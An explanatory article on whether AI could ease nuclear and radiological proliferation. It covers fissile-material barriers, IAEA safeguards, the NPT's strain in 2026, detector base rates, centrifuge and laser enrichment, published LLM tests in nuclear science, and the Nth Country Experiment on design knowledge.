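# AI and nuclear and radiological proliferation

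## The basic terms of nuclear and radiological weapons

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, and of the materials and skills for making them, to states or groups that do not have them. Radiological proliferation is a looser term for the spread of the means to harm people with radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons since 1945, mostly by controlling a few materials that are very hard to make. Artificial intelligence (AI) might help someone build a weapon, but it might also help inspectors, customs officers and intelligence agencies notice the attempt. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a race between technologies that enable proliferation and technologies that improve detection. Whether militaries should use AI in launching weapons they already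 have is a separate subject.

### Explosion, contamination and sabotage

A nuclear explosive gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei in a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split further nuclei. This repeats many times within about a millionth of a second, before the material blows itself apart. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed tens of thousands of people that day.

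A radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material without a nuclear chain reaction. It is usually pictured as an ordinary explosive combined with a radioactive source of the kind used in hospitals and factories. The blast is no bigger than the explosive alone would produce, and most of the damage comes from contamination, cleanup costs, and fear.

Sabotage of a nuclear facility means damaging a reactor or a store of used fuel so that the radioactive material already there escapes. This can release far more material than any dirty bomb could carry, as the 1986 accident at Chernobyl showed. But a power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear weapon, because its fuel is too dilute.

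Some cases are harder to classify. Plutonium scattered by ordinary explosive is a dirty bomb, although plutonium is a weapons material, because no chain reaction takes place. A missile that hits a reactor causes a release of radioactive material but no nuclear explosion. A badly made nuclear device that fizzles, releasing only part of its intended energy, is still a nuclear explosive because a chain reaction takes place, and its blast could be far larger than a dirty bomb's.

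The distinction between nuclear weapons and dirty bombs matters for warnings that AI could help terrorists "go nuclear". Evidence that a language model can explain weapon physics is almost irrelevant to dirty bombs, which require none of that physics. The obstacles to making one are obtaining a strong radioactive source and finding a way to handle it.

### Fissile material and the two routes to it

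Only the nuclear explosive needs fissile material, meaning material that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a nuclear explosion, chiefly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Physicists use "fissile" more broadly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civil nuclear work worldwide, defines it in its glossary as describing any isotope that neutrons of all energies, including slow ones, can split (IAEA, 2022). Isotopes are variants of one element that differ in their number of neutrons. Natural uranium contains fissile atoms in this sense, but nobody could make it explode, so it does not count as fissile material in policy discussions.

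Mined uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapon designers want about 90%. Laws and regulations class uranium enriched to less than 20% as low enriched, and uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched uranium, or HEU. The physics does not change abruptly at 20%, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has raised proliferation concerns about uranium just under that threshold.

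Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so countries make it in reactors. Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. The used fuel contains this plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and reprocessing is the chemical process that separates it. A country with power reactors therefore has a large amount of plutonium, but it could not soon use any of it in a weapon without reprocessing. Whether the country has a reprocessing plant is more informative to an analyst than how many reactors it has.

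The IAEA divides nuclear material into direct-use and indirect-use material. Direct-use material can be used in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. It includes HEU, plutonium and uranium-233, an isotope that reactors make from thorium. All other nuclear material, including low enriched and natural uranium, is indirect-use material.

### Significant quantities

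The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" for each nuclear material, which is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
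| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The uranium figures in kilograms count only the uranium-235. It takes about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% to provide 25 kg of uranium-235, or 125 kg of uranium enriched to exactly 20%. Ten tonnes of natural uranium, at 0.7%, contain about 70 kg of uranium-235, so the entry in tonnes roughly matches the entry in kilograms.

These figures are for planning, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains why it is a mistake to read them as the minimum a bomb requires, as people often do. They help set how often inspectors must visit so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. They allow for material lost in processing, and the IAEA itself warns against confusing them with critical masses. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA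 did the same, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member states would have to agree to pay for the extra visits. The IAEA's figure therefore partly reflects its budget, and a theft or diversion of less than one significant quantity is still cause for concern.

The IAEA also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into finished metal components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU metal, one to three months for material still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched or natural uranium. These estimates assume that the maker already has every necessary plant, has tested the processes and has built the rest of the device. They therefore apply to a well-prepared state, and a group starting from nothing would take much longer.

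### The steps to a weapon

Making and using a nuclear weapon takes five kinds of work:

1. Material. The maker enriches uranium or separates plutonium, or else steals or buys what somebody else has made.
2. Design. Physicists and engineers work out an arrangement that will produce an explosive chain reaction.
3. Fabrication. Chemists, machinists and explosives specialists make the parts and put them together.
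4. Testing. The maker checks that the design works, through computer simulation, experiments without a nuclear explosion, or a full test.
5. Delivery. A state usually wants a warhead that fits a missile or an aircraft. A group might settle for a vehicle.

These steps don't have to follow a strict order. Design work can continue for years while material is being produced, and a maker can skip the full test, as the United States did with the design it used at Hiroshima.

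Some steps are also easier for outsiders to detect than others. Enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large plants, as Allison and Herzog point out, whereas the weapon itself can then be built in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Governments therefore watch nuclear material most closely. Estimates of existing arsenals also depend on it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, based partly on how much plutonium and HEU each state has probably produced.

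AI could in principle help with every step. Allison and Herzog expect language models to guide less experienced staff through building a weapon and to inform choices about enrichment and reprocessing. They also expect modelling software to replace some experiments that outsiders could have noticed. They cite Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to integrate new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier ones. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so states are likely to have people who know how to use it. This answers the worry about adoption, but leaves open how much a well-adopted model would help with work that also requires plants, materials and practical skill.

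The uplift from an AI system, meaning the ability someone gains from it beyond what other available tools would give them, depends on which step is holding the maker back. Suppose, with invented numbers and independent steps, that a group has a 90% chance of managing each of design, fabrication, testing and delivery, but only a 1% chance of getting the material. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.66%. An AI system that made the four easier steps certain would raise that only to 1%. A state that already has the material and is certain to manage testing and delivery, but has a 10% chance at each of design and fabrication, starts with an overall chance of 1%. An AI system that raised both of those chances to 50% would raise the overall chance to 25%.

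### States, groups and the treaty

A state can build enrichment plants and reactors, employ thousands of people and spend decades producing fissile material. These facilities make its programme easier to detect because they stay in one place and need power and supplies. A non-state group has no realistic way of producing fissile material, so it has to steal or buy it. It might then build an improvised nuclear device, a crude nuclear explosive that need not be reliable, compact or safe to store. Inspections and material accounting guard against governments diverting their own material, while guards, locks and border checks are meant to stop thieves and smugglers.

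The main legal barrier for states is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty affirms their right to civil nuclear energy, and all parties, including the nuclear-armed ones, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The right to civil energy creates a lasting problem, because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel could also make HEU. A state can therefore come within reach of a weapon through civil work before it has decided to build one, a condition analysts call nuclear latency.

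Under the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States qualify. Four more states have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India could not join as a nuclear-weapon state because of the cut-off date. The IAEA also inspects some sites in countries that the treaty does not bar from having nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency applied safeguards to particular items and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, and to selected facilities that the five nuclear-weapon states had volunteered.

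In late 2026 the treaty is intact but under strain. Its parties review it every five years, and the conference that closed on 22 May was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the chief obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. But the five nuclear-weapon states had also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes the whole non-proliferation regime as weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February.

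A failed review conference does not change any state's obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed in United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A lack of inspections does more direct damage. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the IAEA still had no access in November to the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and it could not verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium.

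### General-purpose AI and single-task detectors

"AI" here covers two rather different technologies. General-purpose AI means language models, which answer questions and write text and code, and agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Machine learning for detection is narrower, because engineers train each model on examples of one kind of data to do one job. The model is often a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as concerning and benign. The organisation preparing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from nuclear tests, and other teams train models on satellite images or trade records.

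Allison and Herzog argue that companies fund the AI that could help weapon makers, while AI for detecting them depends on governments. Companies improve general models at mathematics, coding and science because customers want those skills, and any value to a weapon designer is a side effect. Hardly anyone outside governments wants a detector of secret enrichment plants, so developing one depends on public money, which has historically come after a crisis. Their argument about funding is plausible, but general and narrow models don't divide so neatly between makers and detectors. An inspector can use a general model to read shipping documents, and a bomb programme could train a narrow model of its own. Detectors also lack real examples to train on because there have been few secret weapons programmes, and more money would not quickly fix that.

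### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector has trouble when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a million shipping containers pass through a port and 10 of them hold contraband. The base rate, which is the share of all cases examined that contain the thing sought, is then 1 in 100,000. The detector catches 99% of the contraband. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, is 0.1%.

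It will catch about 10 of the 10 (9.9 on average). It will also flag 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. Of some 1,010 alarms, then, about 10 are real, or roughly one in a hundred. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

The scan is useful even though only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. Before the scan, any given container had a 1 in 100,000 chance of holding contraband, so an alarm raises the odds about a thousandfold, and officers need to open about a thousand containers instead of a million. Whether that is good enough depends on the response to an alarm. A port can handle a thousand extra searches, but the same error rate would be far too high for a government that treated each alarm as grounds for accusing another state.

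By the same formula, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely changes the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, makes about one alarm in eleven real. Narrowing the search to raise the base rate helps even more. If a tip-off narrows it to 1,000 containers, 5 of which hold contraband, the original detector gives about 5 true alarms and 1 false one.

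A second scan of everything flagged would help about as much if its errors were independent of the first scan's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 10 true alarms and 1 false one. In practice the errors are often related, because harmless cargo that is naturally slightly radioactive, such as ceramic tiles, can set off both scanners.

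## Fissile material as the main barrier

The usual reason for doubting that AI will spread nuclear weapons is that the hardest part of making one is getting the fissile material. The argument has four premises:

1. No nuclear explosive works without kilograms of fissile material.
2. Nobody can mine such material or buy it on an open market.
3. Making it takes large plants, specialised supplies and years of work, and leaves traces that outsiders can find.
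4. AI supplies information. It doesn't supply plants or material.

If all four premises are true, AI does not remove the main barrier. The argument is strong for terrorist groups but weaker for states, because an enrichment plant can be much smaller and cheaper than the third premise suggests. This doesn't make AI look more dangerous, though. Many states could have built such a plant decades ago without AI, so a lack of information is probably not what stops them.

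A country almost certainly needs fissile material to build a nuclear weapon. Reactors also produce neptunium and americium, which could in principle sustain an explosive chain reaction, but a country would still have to run reactors and separate the products. A pure-fusion weapon would work without the fission explosion that sets off today's thermonuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could help established nuclear-armed states develop one. Decades of American research did not produce such a weapon, so a newcomer would be unlikely to begin with one.

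The second premise is true of open markets, but governments hold more than 1,000 tonnes of HEU and several hundred tonnes of separated plutonium. Stealing weapons-usable material is therefore a possible alternative to building a plant to produce it.

### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The cost of the first nuclear weapons is the classic evidence that obtaining fissile material is the hard part of building one. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists American spending through 1945 by site, and the historian Alex Wellerstein calculates the shares of the total in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

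| Part of the project | Cost (dollars of the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, weapon design | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $134 million | 7% |

About 80% of the money therefore went to plants for making fissile material, and Wellerstein argues that the project was more an industrial effort than a scientific one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein explains Germany's failure the same way. Its physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but the country never came close to industrial production.

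These shares probably overstate what a later state would have to spend. The United States did not know which enrichment method would work, so it built three kinds of plant at Oak Ridge as well as the reactors at Hanford, all in wartime haste. The two largest enrichment plants together cost $990 million, more than half the total budget, and both used methods that are now obsolete.

A share of spending is also a poor measure of difficulty. Los Alamos took only 4% of the budget because a few thousand salaries cost less than some of the largest buildings in the world, but that money paid for the work of many of the best physicists of the time. A state without such people could get stuck on the cheapest part of the project, and AI might replace the expertise it lacks.

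The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and each had to build reactors or enrichment plants first. Roughly a dozen states enrich uranium today and fewer than ten reprocess used fuel, although about thirty run power reactors. Most countries with a nuclear industry therefore do not make weapons-usable material, but some of them could. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced members of the NPT that have complete knowledge of the fuel cycle and have not built weapons. The barriers for these states are mostly political.

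### Kemp's centrifuge argument

The most serious challenge to the material barrier is R. Scott Kemp's argument about the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium in gas form to separate out the slightly lighter uranium-235. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that export controls could stop. He adds that a secret centrifuge programme would be extremely difficult to detect.

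Kemp's evidence is mostly historical. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and drew on formerly secret British and American government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, as he explains in MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concludes that technology was once a barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with the kind of minimal technical and human resources that many or most developing countries could now find.

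Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The three wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost about $16 billion in 2012 dollars, by Wellerstein's conversion, or some 800 times as much. The comparison is rough, since Kemp's figure is a low-end estimate for a technology that others had already proved. But even if the plant cost ten times his estimate, almost any government could afford it.

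This seriously weakens the third premise. The plant need not be large, many of the specialised supplies are optional, and the traces may be faint. Time is still a barrier, because a state with a working centrifuge also needs a supply of uranium, a way to convert it chemically, many more machines, and long enough to run them without a breakdown or a bombing raid.

Kemp's claim is about states and does not carry over to terrorist groups. A rich group could perhaps recruit a few dozen technicians, but they would need a steady supply of uranium and years of undisturbed work in somebody's territory, and they could not count on a government to protect them. No non-state group is known to have produced its own fissile material.

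If Kemp is right that most states can build centrifuge plants without much difficulty, better technical advice from AI would add little to what those states can already do. His list of countries that developed centrifuges includes Italy and Sweden, which did not go on to build weapons because they did not want them enough to accept the political consequences. Kemp therefore wants governments to focus more on why states seek weapons.

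The states where AI might matter are those that tried to build nuclear weapons and failed. Kemp told MIT News that the hard part today is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries that could not run one. An AI system might replace some of the engineers they lacked. But Kemp blames political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions more than missing skills, and it's hard to see how an AI system would fix those institutions. A government that cannot tell good engineers from bad ones, or that punishes people who report problems, would probably make poor use of an AI adviser too.

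### Why stolen plans helped less than expected

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, explains more generally why new technology has spread weapons so slowly. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users get access to it, which other countries can hinder with export controls, sabotage or closer monitoring. In adoption, they put it into regular use. In integration, they rebuild their existing programme around it. In stabilisation, other countries try to contain or reverse the effects, for instance with arms control, confidence-building measures or stronger norms. A technology can stall at any of these stages, so easy access is a poor guide to how many weapons will follow.

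Montgomery uses the case of A.Q. Khan to test whether access to technology is enough. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. These transfers did not work quickly. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, lacked the designers' reasons for their choices, and described a design Urenco had already abandoned. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took two years on average. Khan said that his Iranian and Libyan customers lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how to use what he sold them. Because the customers bought similar parts, intelligence agencies that penetrated the network also learned about several programmes at once.

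Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was on balance a success for non-proliferation, which seems too strong. Pakistan did get its enriched uranium and its weapons. North Korea chose a better design and moved production home, which has enlarged its arsenal, although its first test in 2006 used plutonium. The comparison of six years with two is also uneven, because Pakistan was trying to build a more difficult machine. The comparison is better evidence that stolen plans are a poor way to save time than that they do no harm.

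The same reasoning applies only partly to AI. Khan's plans were static documents, whereas an engineer can ask a language model why a part has failed and ask again if the first answer doesn't work. An AI system could therefore supply some of what the plans left out, provided that the reasons are in its training data or it can work them out. It could also have warned Khan's customers that they were buying a bad design. But Montgomery's remaining obstacles (weak industry, rivalry between parts of a programme, and foreign sabotage) have little to do with the quality of advice.

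### 3D printing and laser enrichment

Two newer technologies might weaken the material barrier in a more physical way. One is additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, in which a machine builds a part layer by layer from a digital file. Allison and Herzog argue that printing could let a state make parts for fissile-material production at home, with fewer controlled imports and in less conspicuous factories. AI could help by producing and correcting the digital files.

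Montgomery gives several reasons why this has not happened. Printers are slow and struggle with large components, and printed parts still need manual finishing. Engineers also know less about how these parts behave under stress. Skilled operators are scarce, and governments already control some of the raw materials. Printing centrifuges would not hide their operation, because a hall full of them gives off as much heat as any other enrichment hall. Montgomery reports no evidence that additive manufacturing has raised the risk of proliferation, though the study he cites for this dates from 2017. The Stanley Center likewise describes the risks as "mostly theoretical at this point" and notes that the bodies coordinating export controls have already begun to discuss them. Both judgements are some years old, and printers have improved since. Still, if ordinary machine shops have been good enough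 since the 1980s, as Kemp's history indicates, printing matters less than it first appears, because most states no longer have the difficulty it removes.

Laser enrichment could be a bigger change. It uses light tuned to affect uranium-235 but not uranium-238. If the method proved much more efficient than the centrifuge, a plant of a given output could be smaller and harder to find. GE Hitachi, an American-Japanese reactor company, applied in 2009 to build a commercial laser plant in the United States. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes the prospect of a licence as a potential turning point for both the non-proliferation regime and the industry. Part of the worry was that commercial success would encourage other countries to try laser enrichment.

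The US regulator licensed that plant in 2012, but nobody built it. On 30 November 2026, after a 16-month review, it licensed another in Paducah, Kentucky, which would be the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant (NRC, 2026). The project is expected to cost $1.76 billion and start production in 2030. Its owner, Global Laser Enrichment, has not yet made a final investment decision (Mercer, 2026). If production starts on schedule, 21 years will have passed between the first application and the first commercial product.

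It is unclear how reassuring this is. Some of the delay came from weak demand for enrichment, which would not affect a weapons programme. The Paducah plant is also far larger than a weapons programme would need. Mercer puts its licensed capacity at 47% of all the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of making tens of kilograms of HEU. Laboratory work is a better guide to the difficulty. South Korean scientists enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the IAEA, and produced about a fifth of a gram. They showed that a capable laboratory can make the method work, but only at a scale far below the 25 kilograms.

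### Plutonium is a different problem

Kemp's argument does not apply to plutonium. A state that takes this route needs a reactor as well as a reprocessing plant, and a reactor is hard to hide. Israel found and bombed Syria's undeclared reactor in 2007, before it started up. The used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding, and careless handling of plutonium solutions can set off an accidental chain reaction. Enrichment workers deal with a toxic, corrosive gas, but with far less radiation. The main difficulty in enrichment is making many precise machines and keeping them running.

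Information is not the main difficulty in reprocessing. Scientists published the basic chemistry in the 1950s, and India separated its first plutonium in the mid-1960s in a small plant that took only a few years to build. Japan began building a large commercial plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and had still not opened it thirty years later. A weapons programme would need a plant much more like India's than Japan's, so judging the barrier by Rokkasho's delays would overstate it, just as judging the enrichment barrier by the price of the Paducah laser plant would.

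As far as is publicly known, seven of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons used plutonium in their first ones, while China, Pakistan and South Africa used highly enriched uranium (HEU). For a state today, the plutonium route is probably harder to hide than the uranium route. AI also has less to offer on the plutonium route, because so much of the work is construction and radiation shielding.

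### What AI can speed up in a plant

AI supplies only information, but that information can be very useful to an engineer. A language model can suggest why a machine keeps failing, and a narrower model can learn from sensor readings to spot a fault early or adjust a process as conditions change. Either can help engineers build a computer model of a plant and find some mistakes before construction. In enrichment, these skills apply to the central problem of keeping many machines running. In reprocessing, they might help staff predict how a chemical process will behave or plan repairs in places that people cannot enter.

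Other constraints are physical. A plant's yearly output depends on how many machines it has or how much fuel it can process, and good advice can raise that only so far. A programme must also still obtain controlled supplies. Operating experience is hard to replace too, partly because a fault-detection model needs records from machines that have already run and failed, and a new programme has few of these. By contrast, the current design of the American enrichment company Centrus has more than four million machine-hours of operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026).

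Centrus is also the best available example of AI in a real enrichment project. In March 2026 the company announced that it was using software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to improve engineering, manufacturing, supply chains and regulatory paperwork as it expands its plant at Piketon, Ohio (Centrus, 2026). The two companies said they had identified nearly $300 million in potential savings since late January, and that further changes should shorten manufacturing times. *Centrus and Palantir partner on US uranium enrichment* (Camacho, 2026) adds that the software will provide real-time data on the centrifuges.

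The companies estimate that they might save a tenth of the cost of a $3 billion project, which would be useful but not revolutionary, and they published the estimate to promote their partnership. The schedule is more informative. Centrus started work on a small demonstration plant under a 2019 government contract and began operating it in 2023. It announced the larger expansion in 2025, shipped the first new centrifuge in October 2026 and expects the first new capacity in 2029, World Nuclear News reports. So a licensed company with a proven design, a $900 million government order and AI software still expects to need about four years to add capacity. A weapons programme could skip the licensing and settle for a much smaller plant, but it would lack most of the other advantages.

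Published tests of language models in this field have mostly concerned civil reactors and fusion. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) describes the most detailed of these, a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in May 2025. Fourteen teams of specialists, six working on fusion and eight on fission, used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems from their own research. The models were good at summarising literature, finding gaps in it and planning work. One team drafted a complete concept paper in a few hours. Another used AI-written code to predict how materials degrade, and its predictions accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the data.

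The models did less well on detailed work. No team ended the day with code ready for real use, and some models gave wrong physical values or faulty citations. A team studying how to get more power from an existing reactor received a sensible plan for linking the necessary simulations, but the models could not write working input files for the export-controlled software. Almeldein and colleagues conclude that the successes depended on experts who knew what to ask and could check the answers.

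Allison and Herzog cite this workshop when they suggest that language models may guide decisions about enrichment, reactor modelling and reprocessing. The workshop supports the claim about reactor modelling, but none of its fourteen projects concerned enrichment or reprocessing, so those claims are extrapolation. It also did not measure uplift, since no comparison teams did the same tasks without AI. The participants were already experts, whereas the worrying case is a programme with too few experts.

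The workshop's findings on coding are also out of date, because models have become much better at it since May 2025. Question-and-answer tests show a similar change in basic knowledge. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 100 expert-written questions about nuclear science, and even the best models of the time did poorly. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) has about 1,240 questions with true-or-false, numerical or written answers. Models now generally do well on the factual questions but considerably worse on calculation and conceptual reasoning. Such tests measure a model's knowledge reasonably well, but they cannot show whether a model would help a team get a plant running sooner.

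The time AI could save depends on how much of a programme is spent on design, modelling and fault-finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this work takes three years, and that construction, purchasing and operation take seven. If AI halved the first part, the programme would take eight and a half years instead of ten. If AI did the first part instantly, the programme would still take seven. A programme that would otherwise lose six years to design problems, as Pakistan's did, has far more to gain than one that already has a good design.

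Allison and Herzog are among those most worried about AI and proliferation, but they accept that "throughput and material constraints" would still apply to a state with superintelligent design aids. Their mathematical model caps how far technology can help a secret programme. They assume a value for this cap because nobody has measured it. When they raise it by about a sixth, the expected number of undetected weapons programmes over ten years grows by roughly 15% in the scenarios with the fastest AI progress and hardly changes in those with the slowest.

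## Design knowledge and hands-on skill

Anyone who has fissile material must still design and build a weapon, which takes both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so strangers can copy it and learn from it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from one another, such as riding a bicycle, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An AI system might work out a skill that could be written down but hasn't been, but it's hard to see how a system that communicates mainly in text would pass on a skill that can't be written down.

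Language models learn mostly from text, so they can most easily supply explicit knowledge. This is also the easiest kind for a determined physicist to get elsewhere, which limits the uplift. Tacit knowledge is scarcer, so an AI system that could supply it would make a much bigger difference.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence on explicit knowledge comes from a secret exercise at Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. By early 1964 four countries had tested such weapons, and American officials worried about the next, or "Nth", country to do so. Livermore wanted to know whether that country could design a weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that gets government records declassified, has published the surviving reports with commentary.

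The exercise began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics and had no experience with weapons. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that, even in small numbers, would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use published literature and unclassified help with computing, but no classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give away an answer. The laboratory still had to give them security clearances, since US law makes such a design secret as soon as anyone creates it.

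The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three, and about three person-years of effort. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of weapon used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and said they could have finished the simpler type much sooner. Two critics of the design, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a government might care more about quick results. Three years is therefore probably longer than a basic design requires.

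In April 1967 the design went through a "hypothetical test", since nobody had built the device. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited the report, told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

Outsiders cannot check this verdict. The US Department of Energy released part of the main report in 1995 after a request from the National Security Archive, and later released part of a second. Its reviewers removed most of the design, the main conclusions and the list of publications the physicists used. The Nuclear Museum's history of the experiment notes that some experts doubted the result, and that redactions make it unclear how serious Eby and Germain's objections were. But Frank told officials that the experiment's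 success was one of only two facts about it that were not secret, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. The physicists probably succeeded, though nobody outside the government can say how well.

They succeeded only on paper. They did not have to produce plutonium, make any parts or hide their work, and they assumed that their country had laboratories, explosives plants and fabrication shops. An appendix put the cost of the plutonium facilities at $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. If "several hundred" means 300, the whole design effort equalled about 1% of one year's labour at those facilities. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

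The experiment therefore gives a baseline for judging uplift from AI. A state with a few good physicists could probably produce a basic design in about three person-years using a 1960s library and computer. Its team could do this while others were still producing the fissile material, so an AI model that did the same work in an afternoon would hardly change when the state got its first weapon.

A group with weaker physicists would have more to gain. A model could explain the literature, check their calculations and give them the quick feedback on ideas that Livermore's managers took care to prevent. But weaker physicists are also less likely to notice when the model is wrong. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought that terrorists could develop a nuclear weapon, but only with great technical skill and a lot of resources.

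The experiment's findings also don't extend to more advanced weapons. Its physicists thought their design was credible without a full test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one.

### The case for "uninvention"

Frank told his audiences that many people after the Second World War had believed the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) built on this idea in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that if weapon designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them. Later generations would still have the physics textbooks, but they would have to go through something like the original invention again. In that qualified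 sense, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence from history and from interviews with American designers. Physicists in the Manhattan Project at first expected the weapon to be easy to design once they had the material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the work would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

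Copying was also slow. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy it, with the help of scientists who had worked on the original, and took even longer. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the best computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States had full design experience.

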